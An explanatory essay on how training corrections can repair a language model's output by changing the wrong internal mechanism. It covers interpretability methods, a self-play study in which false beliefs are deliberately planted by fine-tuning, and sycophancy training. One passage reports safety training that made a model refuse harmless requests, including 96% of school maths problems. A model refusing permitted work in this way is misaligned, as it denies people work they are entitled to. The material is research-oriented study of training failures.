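# When a correction fixes the wrong internal mechanism in a trained model

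## Corrections, training updates and the parts of a network

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of stored numbers. Developers design a training procedure that adjusts these numbers automatically using a very large body of text, and the model develops abilities such as translation or arithmetic in the process. When the finished model makes mistakes, developers often train it further. They supply the right answer, a lower reward for the wrong one, or a written comment, and the procedure adjusts the numbers again until the mistake goes away. A *correction* is any training signal meant to remove an error in this way.

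Most corrections concern only the output and don't identify which part of the model's internal processing went wrong. The developers seldom know either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that people design the training process, but the network learns its own mechanisms, which its developers almost never understand. A *mechanism* is a part of the internal processing that does an identifiable job, such as recalling a fact or reading a unit. When a correction doesn't identify the faulty mechanism, training can make the output right by changing a different one. The original fault then remains, and a mechanism that used to work may now be wrong.

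### Inside the network

The stored numbers are the model's *weights*, or parameters. Leading models have more than a trillion of them, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of training experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines. Training changes the weights, but they stay fixed while the model answers a question. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes from those weights and a particular input, so they differ from input to input. Most experiments on what a model is doing read or change activations.

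A model splits its input into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of several dozen *layers* then processes these lists. Each layer contains two kinds of block. An *attention* block lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions. For example, attention can bring in the word "river" from nearby to help the model interpret "bank" correctly (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). An *MLP* block (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that attention mainly moves and combines information, while MLP blocks transform it and often retrieve facts.

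Both kinds of block read from and write to the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that each position carries through the layers. Every block adds its output to what is already there. If $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_{\ell}$ is the stream after that layer's attention block has written to it, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

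The stream at the last layer is therefore the sum of the original input and the contributions of all the blocks. A correction can shift one term in this sum to offset an error in another.

A block, or a unit within a block, can have more than one job. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) respond to several unrelated things, and that some information is spread over several layers. For example, a mechanism for reading units of measurement may involve pieces of many blocks, and those pieces may also serve other purposes. Researchers use the word *circuit* for a map of the components that together produce a behaviour and of the connections between them.

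### How training changes the weights

In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and each update shifts the weights to reduce the prediction error. Everything after that is post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual order as training on example instructions and answers, then building a model that scores outputs, then reinforcement learning. These later stages use much less computation. Türkoğlu reports that pre-training OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computation. For its instruction-following successor, InstructGPT, training on examples took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. A correction made during post-training acts on a network whose mechanisms mostly exist already.

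*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an input with a good response, and each update makes the tokens of that response more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, something scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable than low-scoring ones. The score may come from a reward model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer, or from a simple rule. Training with simple rules can improve a model a great deal. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that Türkoğlu discusses, was rewarded for the accuracy and format of its answers, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

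Whatever the signal, the training procedure has to turn one assessment of an output into separate changes to an enormous number of weights. This is the *credit assignment* problem, which Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, compares to working out which moves in a chess game contributed most to winning or losing. The standard method for neural networks is backpropagation, which works backwards from the output and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error.

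Fine-tuning need not touch the original weights at all. In low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two much thinner matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product acts as an add-on:

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through a typical case, a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a *rank* (the width of the thin matrices) of 16. LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers there instead of 16.8 million. Little seems to be lost. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples, and that in reinforcement learning it did so even at rank 1.

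A small update can still change many parts of a network. LoRA limits how complicated the change to each matrix can be, but developers commonly attach it to matrices throughout the network, and Thinking Machines got worse results when they attached it to the attention blocks alone. LoRA also doesn't direct the change towards the mechanism that caused an error.

### A wrong dose

In a hypothetical example, a model calculates a drug dose for a patient who weighs 20 kg. The dose is 15 mg per kg, so the right answer is 300 mg. The model answers 660 mg and shows no working.

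The model may have converted the patient's weight to 44 pounds and multiplied by the correct rate of 15 mg per kg, which gives 44 × 15 = 660. Or it may have kept the weight at 20 kg and recalled a wrong rate of 33 mg per kg, which gives 20 × 33 = 660. The correction "the answer is 300" fits both explanations equally well.

Suppose the unit is at fault, and training responds by lowering the drug's stored rate to about 6.8. The model still converts 20 kg to 44 pounds, and 44 × 6.8 is about 300. This drug's doses are now correct for patients of every weight, so testing more patients would not expose the problem. But the stored rate is now wrong, and the model will give that wrong rate if asked for it. Every other drug's dose is also still 2.2 times too high, because the model still converts the weight to pounds.

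For the opposite mishap, suppose the stored rate really was 33, but training changes how the network reads the patient's weight, so that 20 kg counts as about 9. This dose again comes out right (9.1 × 33 is about 300). In this version the correction creates new errors, because the doses of the other drugs, which had been correct, are now less than half of what they should be. Each mishap is a *wrong-mechanism change*, in which training corrects the output by changing something other than the part at fault.

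Language models make both kinds of error. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) sorts models' failures on MedCalc-Bench, a test built from calculators that doctors use, into categories that include unit conversion errors and wrong or distorted formulas. The original test scored only the final number. When Wang and colleagues separately checked the choice of formula, the values taken from the patient's notes and the arithmetic, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. Stricter rounding may account for part of that fall, because the original test accepted any answer within 5% of the reference. Still, some answers with the right final value rested on faulty steps, and a correction based only on final values would have rewarded them. The separate checks cover only the steps that a model writes down, which may differ from what the network computes internally.

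### What a correction reveals about the cause

A right answer gives the size and direction of the error. In the dose example, the output was 2.2 times too high, and a pharmacist might recognise 2.2 as the number of pounds in a kilogram. That doesn't prove the model made a unit error, because a stored rate of 33 instead of 15 would give the same factor. A fully worked solution also shows the multiplication of 20 by 15, and training on it gives the model a target for each written step. But it doesn't show which of those steps the model had been getting wrong.

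A score carries much less information. If the model gets 0 for answering 660, the signal does not even contain the number 300. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward as a single bit per attempt, with very little information about what went wrong or how to fix it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) also treats a bare score as an information bottleneck, because it hides details that were available during grading, such as the error message from a failed program.

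One Thinking Machines experiment used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the whole run supplied about 320,000 bits, while the smallest LoRA add-on for that model has about 3 million trainable numbers. Thinking Machines reasonably presents this as the reason such small add-ons are sufficient for reinforcement learning. But so few bits also cannot single out one setting of so many numbers. Many different settings would earn the same rewards, and which one the model ends up with depends on its starting weights and the details of the training procedure.

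Scores and bare answers are usually *outcome-level* signals, which judge only the final output and ignore the steps or internal processing behind it. A comment in words can also identify the faulty step, as in "You converted the weight to pounds, but the rate is per kilogram." Song and colleagues count this ability to localize an error among the advantages of text feedback. But the quality of a comment depends on the commenter's diagnosis, and a reviewer who sees only "660 mg" has to guess between the two explanations. Training must also incorporate the comment's content into the weights. When Song and colleagues applied ordinary reinforcement learning to conversations in which a model received a comment and tried again, second attempts improved, but first attempts, made without any comment, barely improved.

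### Testing what a component does

If the output cannot separate a wrong unit from a wrong rate, the remaining option is to look inside the network.

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. For the dose model, they could record activations on many questions and train a probe to recover the model's internal value for the patient's weight. If that value is 44, the unit is the most likely cause of the error, but the probe can't confirm this. Barez and colleagues warn that a successful probe shows that information is present, but later layers may never use it. The probe may also have detected something that is only correlated with the property.

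In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared what probes could read from six openly available models with the models' own answers, before and after post-training. For true and false statements containing negations, probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model. Several models still answered poorly before post-training, which then repaired their answers. In these cases the models already had the information, and the fault lay mostly in how they turned it into an answer.

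Laubrock also ran a training study, adding 2,000 news texts, correctly labelled as human-written or AI-written, to a fine-tuning set. The model's judgments improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed on chat messages, where it tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones. Probes on the texts themselves changed little. Training on correct labels still produced a rule that failed on another kind of text. The study covers only one type of judgment, in German, but few experiments show the effect so clearly.

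To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene in its computation. In *activation patching*, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt while replacing the output of one block with the saved version. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that block carries information about the landmark. Repeating the swap for every block shows where the model carries that information. In the dose model, one could swap activations between two drugs for the same patient to find where the rate enters, then between two patients for the same drug to find where the weight enters.

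Swapping healthy activations into a failing run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while swapping faulty ones into a healthy run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. For example, a model might calculate a dose from a weight and a rate. If it gets both wrong, repairing either one alone leaves the dose wrong, so a researcher who ran only the first test on each part might conclude that neither matters.

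*Ablation* is a blunter method, in which the researcher removes a component's contribution by setting its activations to zero or to their average, then observes what breaks. The results can be hard to interpret because a component may serve several purposes and other components may compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important component looked much less important than it was. Even careful studies identify mechanisms only partially. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for.

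With these tools, researchers can study a corrected model's internal mechanisms as well as its answers. They can then ask what determines which change training makes when several would remove an error, and how often training changes the wrong mechanism.

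## Why a corrected answer does not show which mechanism changed

In the dose example, a model with a wrong unit and a model with a wrong rate gave the same wrong answer, and after a correction both answer 300 mg. That answer does not show whether training repaired the fault or worked around it. We cannot say that training changed the wrong mechanism unless we can first identify which mechanism was at fault.

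### Defining the responsible mechanism

The *responsible mechanism* is the one whose repair alone would remove the error, both in the corrected case and in the other cases where the same fault appears. Suppose the model converts every weight to pounds, even when the drug's rate is per kilogram. The fault is then in the choice of unit. Repairing only that choice would correct the dose of this drug and of every other drug with a rate per kilogram. Lowering this drug's stored rate to 6.8 corrects only this drug's dose, so the stored rate was not responsible.

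Patching activations from a correct run into a failing run comes close to repairing the component that receives them. In some networks, two components can each produce the same error. Repairing only one of them then leaves the error in place, and the responsible mechanism is the pair.

A *wrong-mechanism change* corrects the output by altering something other than the mechanism responsible for the error. It can do harm in three ways, which may occur together. The first is that the fault stays in place while another change masks its effect. For example, training might lower the stored rate while the model still wrongly converts weights to pounds.

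Training can also install a *replacement rule*, a new wrong rule that fits the corrected cases but fails on others. Suppose a model has a habit of converting patients' weights to pounds, and every correction involves a drug dosed per kilogram. If the model learns never to convert a weight, all the corrected doses will be right, but doses for drugs measured per pound will now be wrong. At 7 mg per pound, a 20 kg patient (about 44 pounds) needs 44 × 7 = 308 mg, but the corrected model answers 20 × 7 = 140 mg. A question about such a drug is a *neighbour case*, an input close to the corrected one on which the old, faulty rule already gave the right answer.

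Training can also change a mechanism that many tasks share, so that unrelated behaviour changes too. For example, a model that has stopped converting units altogether may get road distances wrong.

Each kind of harm needs its own test. Testing other drugs dosed per kilogram reveals a masked fault, and testing neighbouring cases reveals a replacement rule. A change in a shared mechanism may show up only on tasks unrelated to doses.

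### The underdetermination argument

Let $y^*(x)$ be the true answer to a question $x$, and $b(x)$ the answer that the old, faulty rule gives. The model errs where $b(x) \neq y^*(x)$, and on neighbour cases $b(x) = y^*(x)$. The argument that a corrected answer leaves the mechanism open has three premises:

1. A correction constrains the model's outputs only on cases where the model erred.
2. Several different internal changes would make the outputs right on those cases.
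3. Training settles on one of these changes by criteria other than which mechanism was at fault.

If all of this is true, the corrected cases will look the same whether or not the responsible mechanism changed. This limits what we can learn from those cases, but we can't infer from it how often training changes the wrong mechanism. Each premise also holds only to a degree.

When developers correct a model, they can include examples that it already handles well, so that training penalises any change that spoils them. How much this helps depends on which examples they choose. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained an uncensored version of the language model Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests. They also rewrote those requests to remove the harm but keep most of the wording. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening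 it legally. The model refused about 4% of the rewritten requests before training, and all of them after training on harmful requests alone.

A few hundred harmless examples that matched the wording of the harmful ones limited the spread of refusals far better than thousands of general examples. When Xue and colleagues added about 22,000 general harmless examples, the model refused 96% of the problems in a set of school mathematics questions. When they instead used 248 matched examples, it refused 1%. On a benchmark for needless refusals, the rate fell from almost 100% to 59%, but this was still well above the 17% measured before any training. The share of harmful requests that got through on one test also rose from 1% to 8%.

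*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) also found that safety training made models refuse more than 20% of prompts that merely looked toxic. According to the paper, this happens because an update that makes refusal more likely on one prompt has the same effect on other prompts that the network represents similarly. Some reinforcement learning methods worsen the problem because they learn from differences in reward between several attempts at one problem, and there are no differences when every attempt succeeds. Neighbour cases that the model always gets right could limit the change, but they have no direct influence on training under these methods.

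There is good evidence that different internal changes can fit the same examples. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data, which asked whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test questions, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor.

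The BERT result is old and the model tiny by current standards, but newer systems show the same pattern. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recognition model six times from identical starting weights. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the examples and which units training switched off at random. On speech like the training data, the six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a more varied collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the familiar speech had the highest. More varied training data reduced the seed's influence on the gaps between groups of speakers but did not remove it. Neither experiment identified the mechanisms, though runs that behave so differently must also differ internally.

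Researchers have found different mechanisms that solve the same task in small networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. Small changes in the training settings or starting weights led networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms from the same training examples, and some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a single abstract algorithm behind such solutions, so the number of distinct mechanisms depends partly on the level of description.

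Training is known to favour the change that is easiest to learn. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) explains that the training error falls as soon as a model has learned one easy feature, such as a familiar phrase, even if it has not learned the features that require deeper reasoning. Once the error is low, there is little pressure to learn the rest.

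The right repair can also be the easier one to learn. If the corrections cover forty drugs, fixing the choice of unit once may be simpler than adjusting forty stored rates. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) concludes that a preference for simple solutions does not reliably help or harm performance on new cases. In one of its experiments, the model relied most on the robust feature at intermediate amounts of data, but with more data it switched to a more complex solution that predicted the training data better.

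Reinforcement learning also tends to keep the new model close to the old one. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) measured closeness by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to possible outputs. In a toy experiment, a network saw an image of a digit and had to name any even digit if the image was even, or any odd digit if it was odd, so many different sets of answers were fully correct. Reinforcement learning ended near the network's original answers. Supervised training moved the network toward whatever answers the labels specified, and the network forgot more of an unrelated task than it did with reinforcement learning. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose correct labels that were as close as possible to the original answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

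This preference should limit damage to unrelated abilities, but it cannot show where the fault is, because KL divergence on the training questions depends only on the model's outputs. Two repairs that give identical output probabilities on those questions have the same divergence, even if one changes the unit and the other changes the rate.

### Whether any single mechanism is at fault

One objection is that the idea of a wrong mechanism assumes the network is more neatly organized than it is. If processing is spread over many components and several repairs work equally well, there may be no particular mechanism that training should have changed.

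Experiments give the objection some support. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations per circuit.

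Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a milder version of this in three real language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The questions required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to his enemy, Scar. Copying in the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of neurons. In one model, the full group changed the preferred answer on 10 questions, and on 3 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it too. The same was true for 7 of 10 questions in another model and 7 of 8 in the third. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning that several separate causes are each enough to produce the same effect.

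But the definition of the responsible mechanism requires only a way to rank repairs, not a unique set of neurons, and researchers can rank repairs by how they behave on further cases. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of test. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits looked different, but the connections found with one group of words also worked on the other groups. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, so the different circuits described the same computation on this task.

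To check that their method could also detect differences, the researchers trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or recall from memory, depending on a cue. The method found different circuits with different functions in these networks. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) likewise reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Whether two candidate mechanisms are the same therefore needs to be tested in each case.

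The choice of intervention also matters. In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while removing random neurons did almost nothing. Yet replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other cities barely changed the result. The model needed those neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about the particular city. Someone who relied on removal alone could easily have mistaken them for the source of one wrong capital.

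So the objection succeeds against any claim that one exact set of neurons must be responsible for the error, but it doesn't show that all repairs are equally good. If two repaired models gave the same answers in every further case, calling one repair wrong would have no practical meaning. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view of this sort, in which an explanation need only support prediction and control. But a model with a lowered rate and a model with a repaired unit give different answers about the next drug, however widely each change is spread through the network. The weakness of this reply is that nobody can test every further case, and a new case can change how the repairs rank.

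### Correcting false beliefs through self-play

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) followed several known errors through repeated rounds of correction in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* In self-play, a model writes its own exercises and trains on its own successful answers. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, an openly available language model with 4 billion parameters, and most exercises were to predict what a short program would print.

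In each round, the model received 3,000 requests to write a task. An answer key supplied the supposedly right output, and the model attempted each task eight times. The loop kept tasks on which one to seven attempts matched the key, a range Chauhan and colleagues call the pass band. It then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on up to two matching solutions per task, and the updated model wrote the next round of tasks.

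A "false belief" in this study is a consistent error on questions with a known right answer. The model had two natural errors. The programming language Python rounds a number ending in .5 to the nearest even whole number, so 54.5 becomes 54, but the model tended to round it to 55. It did so in 61% of samples on questions that exposed this error. It also mishandled division and remainders with negative numbers in 41% of samples. The researchers planted two more errors by fine-tuning. The first was counting "the k-th smallest" from zero, so that the second smallest became the third, and the second was reading "at most n" as "less than n". After strong planting, the model made the first error in 100% of samples and the second in 92%. After weaker planting, it made them in 99% and 75%.

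A task can directly correct such a belief only if it passes three gates. The generator must write a task on which the belief gives the wrong answer. The answer key $\kappa(x)$ must give the true one. And the number of matching attempts, $h(x)$, must fall within the pass band:

$$b(x) \neq y^*(x), \qquad \kappa(x) = y^*(x), \qquad 1 \leq h(x) \leq 7.$$

For the planted beliefs, Chauhan and colleagues compared two sources of the key. In one set of runs, the model wrote a task description and a program, and the program's output was the key. In the other, a copy of the model from before the planting wrote a separate program from the same description, and that program supplied the key. A control group never trained on tasks about the planted errors.

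Running the model's own program did not help, because the misreading was already in the code. On all 1,302 "at most" tasks that the researchers checked, the program counted only values below the limit, so executing it correctly gives the wrong count every time. The independent key was usually right, and the share of true answers rose in all four runs. The table shows the results after three rounds. An overcount is an answer above the true count on a neighbour case, and the last two columns are for the runs with the independent key.

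| Planting and run | True answers before | True answers, own program as key | True answers, independent key | Overcounts before | Overcounts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, first | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Strong, second | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Weak, first | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Weak, second | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The independent key came from a model that the researchers knew was free of the planted error. Developers correcting an unknown error have no such model, and Chauhan and colleagues present the result as an upper limit on what an independent key can do.

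A correct answer key was not always enough to correct the model. In the first strongly planted run, the independent key was correct on 395 of 428 tasks about the k-th smallest value, but the model almost never produced the right answer in its eight attempts, and only one of these tasks passed the filter in the first round. After six rounds, the error rate had fallen only from 100% to 96%. In one other run, the same belief began to weaken after a slow start, and the researchers don't know why.

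For the natural beliefs, running the program gives a correct answer key, because the questions are only about what the code does. Errors on the rounding questions fell from about 61% to 4% in both runs, and errors on division and remainders fell from about 41% to 10% in one run and 6% in the other. But some of this improvement could have happened without the correct key. Rounding errors also fell in two control runs that excluded every task on which these beliefs gave the wrong answer, to 37% in one and 56% in the other.

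### How the "at most" correction went wrong

The overcounts came from neighbour cases. When the limit itself does not appear in a list, "less than n" and "at most n" give the same count, so the planted model had misread these questions but still answered them correctly. As the independent key corrected the planted error, the model began to count the nearest value above the limit. In one sample, it counted 17 among the prices that were at most 16.

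A simple rule describes this behaviour: find the smallest value in the list that is equal to or above the limit, and count everything up to and including it. Take the list 3, 5, 8, 9:

| Rule | Limit 8 (in the list) | Limit 7 (not in the list) |
|---|---|---|
| True reading, "at most" | 3 | 2 |
| Planted error, "less than" | 2 | 2 |
| Replacement rule | 3 | 3 |

With a limit of 8, the replacement rule and the truth agree, and no number of questions of this kind can separate them. A test made only of formerly wrong cases consists entirely of such questions, because the planted error gives a wrong count only when the limit is in the list. After six rounds, the first run answered 88% of these questions correctly, which looks like a nearly complete repair. On 50 neighbour cases, its accuracy had meanwhile fallen from 37 right answers to 23. (These are the answers the model considers most probable,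 one for each question.)

In the first run, Chauhan and colleagues found that the model overcounted in 78% of samples when the next value was one above the limit and in 26% when it was three or more above, compared with 14% and 0% before the correction. The model never overcounted when the list contained nothing above the limit, so it had not simply learned to add one. However, the rule is only approximate. It predicts the exact size of most overcounts in the strongly planted runs, but of only 36% and 53% in the two weakly planted ones.

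The researchers offer three explanations for the rule. The training tasks were one-sided, since only 4 of 10,924 "at most" tasks had a limit that was absent from the list. The loop also selected solutions only by their final answer, and 11% of the written solutions the researchers could analyse reached the right count despite listing a value above the limit. Every example used for planting also had the limit in the list, so the model may have learned to expect it there. Any of these could have produced the rule, and the researchers ran no experiment to tell them apart.

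The researchers tried to supply the missing cases by asking the planted model for lists that did not contain the limit, but it wrote none in the 2,061 tasks that they could check. Often it put the request into the wording of the task instead, for example by adding that the limit itself does not count, which makes the planted error the right answer. The model from before the planting produced the missing cases in 27% of its checkable tasks, though it often reworded the task in the same way. Nobody has yet tested whether training on real neighbour cases would have prevented the replacement rule.

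Results for the natural beliefs were less consistent. After training with true keys, the model gave the remainder of −90 divided by 9 as 9 instead of 0. It made this kind of error, giving the divisor as the remainder, in 29% to 38% of samples, up from 10% before training. That fits a rule of adding the divisor whenever the signs differ, which gave the right answer in all the corrected cases. But the error also rose to 19% in one control run, so one-sided corrections cannot be its only cause. A replacement rule for rounding appeared in only one of the two runs, and none appeared for whole-number division, although those corrections were just as one-sided.

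The study used one small model with two random seeds for each setting, and two of its four errors were artificial. It examined only outputs and written solutions, so the overcounts show that the model did not learn the true rule, but not which mechanism changed inside the network. The planted misreading may remain beneath a second adjustment, or training may have changed it into something new. Telling these apart would require intervening on the activations.

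### Neighbour cases in training against sycophancy

A similar problem affects a correction that developers actually want to make. Language models often abandon a right answer merely because a user objects, which is a form of *sycophancy*. In the neighbour cases, the model's first answer was wrong and it then receives good evidence. The model should change its answer in these cases, and a model that yields easily usually will.

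Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four open models to keep correct answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gave in to unsupported objections 32.9 percentage points less often. But it also corrected its own mistakes less often when given evidence, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 48.9 points when the user stated it. A rule of never changing an answer would fit the training examples perfectly and also cause this failure to correct mistakes.

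The side effect did not always occur. On questions about little-known people and things, the same kind of training made the same model both firmer under pressure and more responsive to evidence. Training on both kinds of conversation together reduced yielding on the fact-checking questions by 26.4 points without reducing justified changes of mind. But Ma and colleagues found that this joint training failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

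*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models accept a claim from a user and from a source described as reliable. The two rates rose and fell together across models, including when the researchers applied simple measures against sycophancy. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads contribute both to giving in under pressure and to changing an answer in response to evidence, which may explain why the two rates move together.

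## How gradient descent distributes blame among weights

When two behaviours share neurons, a correction aimed at one can easily change the other. *Gradient descent* moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the weight's *gradient*, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes.

Backpropagation computes all the gradients in one backward pass. It performs *structural* credit assignment, which divides blame among the parts of a network rather than among successive steps of reasoning. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge et al., 2024) defines credit assignment as pinpointing which components are responsible for an error. Backpropagation doesn't quite do that, because a gradient measures how sensitive the error is to a weight, and the error can be very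 sensitive to a weight that isn't wrong. Similarly, if a car pulls to the left because of a flat tyre, turning the steering wheel is the quickest way to straighten its course, even though the steering wheel isn't broken.

### What a gradient contains

Consider a weight $w_{ji}$ that carries a signal from unit $i$ to unit $j$. In the standard equations, which Ororbia (2023), in *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, sets out for a simple layered network, its gradient is

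$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ji}} = \delta_j\, z_i, \qquad \delta_j = \phi'(h_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k.$$

Here $L$ is the error, $z_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $\delta_j$ is the blame passed back from the output to unit $j$. It equals the blame at each unit $k$ that $j$ feeds into times the connecting weight $w_{kj}$, summed over all such units and scaled by $\phi'(h_j)$, the slope of unit $j$'s response to its input.

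A weight therefore has a large gradient when the unit before it is active, the unit after it responds readily, and strong connections lead from that second unit to the wrong output. The formula has no term for the value the weight should have. Guergiuev, Lillicrap and Richards (2016), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, stress that the effect of changing an early connection depends on the current connections downstream. *Credit Assignment Through Broadcasting a Global Error Vector* (2021) points out that even the direction of the change depends on them. A wrong weight late in the network therefore changes how much blame the earlier weights receive.

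Networks can learn from much cruder blame than this. In *feedback alignment*, fixed random numbers replace the downstream weights $w_{kj}$ in the backward pass. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* shows that a network can still learn if the resulting signal points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from backpropagation's. As Etter explains, the forward weights adjust during training until the random feedback becomes useful. The method works well in shallow networks but less well in deeper ones, according to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*. Since error can fall even when the blame is partly random, a falling error is weak evidence that training has assigned blame to the right weights.

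### Two weights and one error

A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Its output is $f = w_1 w_2$, with $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 3$, so it answers 6. The correction says that the answer should be 3. With the usual squared error, $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(f-3)^2$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (f-3)\,w_2 = 9, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (f-3)\,w_1 = 6.$$

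Each gradient is the error multiplied by the other weight. At first, $w_1$ changes one and a half times as fast as $w_2$, only because $w_2$ is larger.

When the steps are very small, $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ fall at the same rate, so the difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ stays at its starting value of $4 - 9 = -5$. Training stops once $w_1 w_2 = 3$. The only positive weights that satisfy both conditions are $w_1 \approx 1.19$ and $w_2 \approx 2.53$.

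The update is the same whichever weight was wrong, because the weights, output and target are the same in both cases. If $w_1$ was wrong and should have been 1, training has nearly corrected it but has also reduced $w_2$, which was correct, by 16%. If $w_2$ was wrong and should have been 1.5, training has made less than a third of the needed change and has reduced $w_1$, which was correct, by 41%.

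The first task's answer is now exactly right, but the damage shows up when another task depends on one of the weights. Suppose a second task's answer is just $w_2$. If $w_1$ was at fault, the second task correctly gave 3 before the correction and now gives 2.53. If $w_2$ was at fault, the second task should give 1.5, but the correction has only lowered its answer from 3 to 2.53, which is still 69% too high.

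Song, Millidge and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. If its brain used backpropagation, the correction would weaken the connections from sight to sound. Some of these also lead to smell, so the bear would have a weaker expectation of smelling salmon on its next visit. In a simulation of this example, the smell output, which was already correct, first moved away from its target. It recovered only with further training, and could do so because each update also included the right answer for smell.

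The researchers also measured how directly an update moves a network's outputs towards their targets. In networks without hidden layers, the outputs moved straight towards the targets. In deeper networks, the path was less direct because changes in one layer interfered with changes in others. In their simulations, a method that adjusts the activations first and then changes the weights to match reduced this interference.

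### What decides each weight's share

The division of blame depends partly on how a network stores its numbers. In the dose example, suppose the model multiplies the patient's 20 kg by a conversion factor of 2.2, which should be 1, and by the drug's rate of 15 mg per kg. If training can change both the factor and the rate, very small steps towards 300 mg bring the factor to about 1.01 and the rate to about 14.9, which is almost exactly the right repair.

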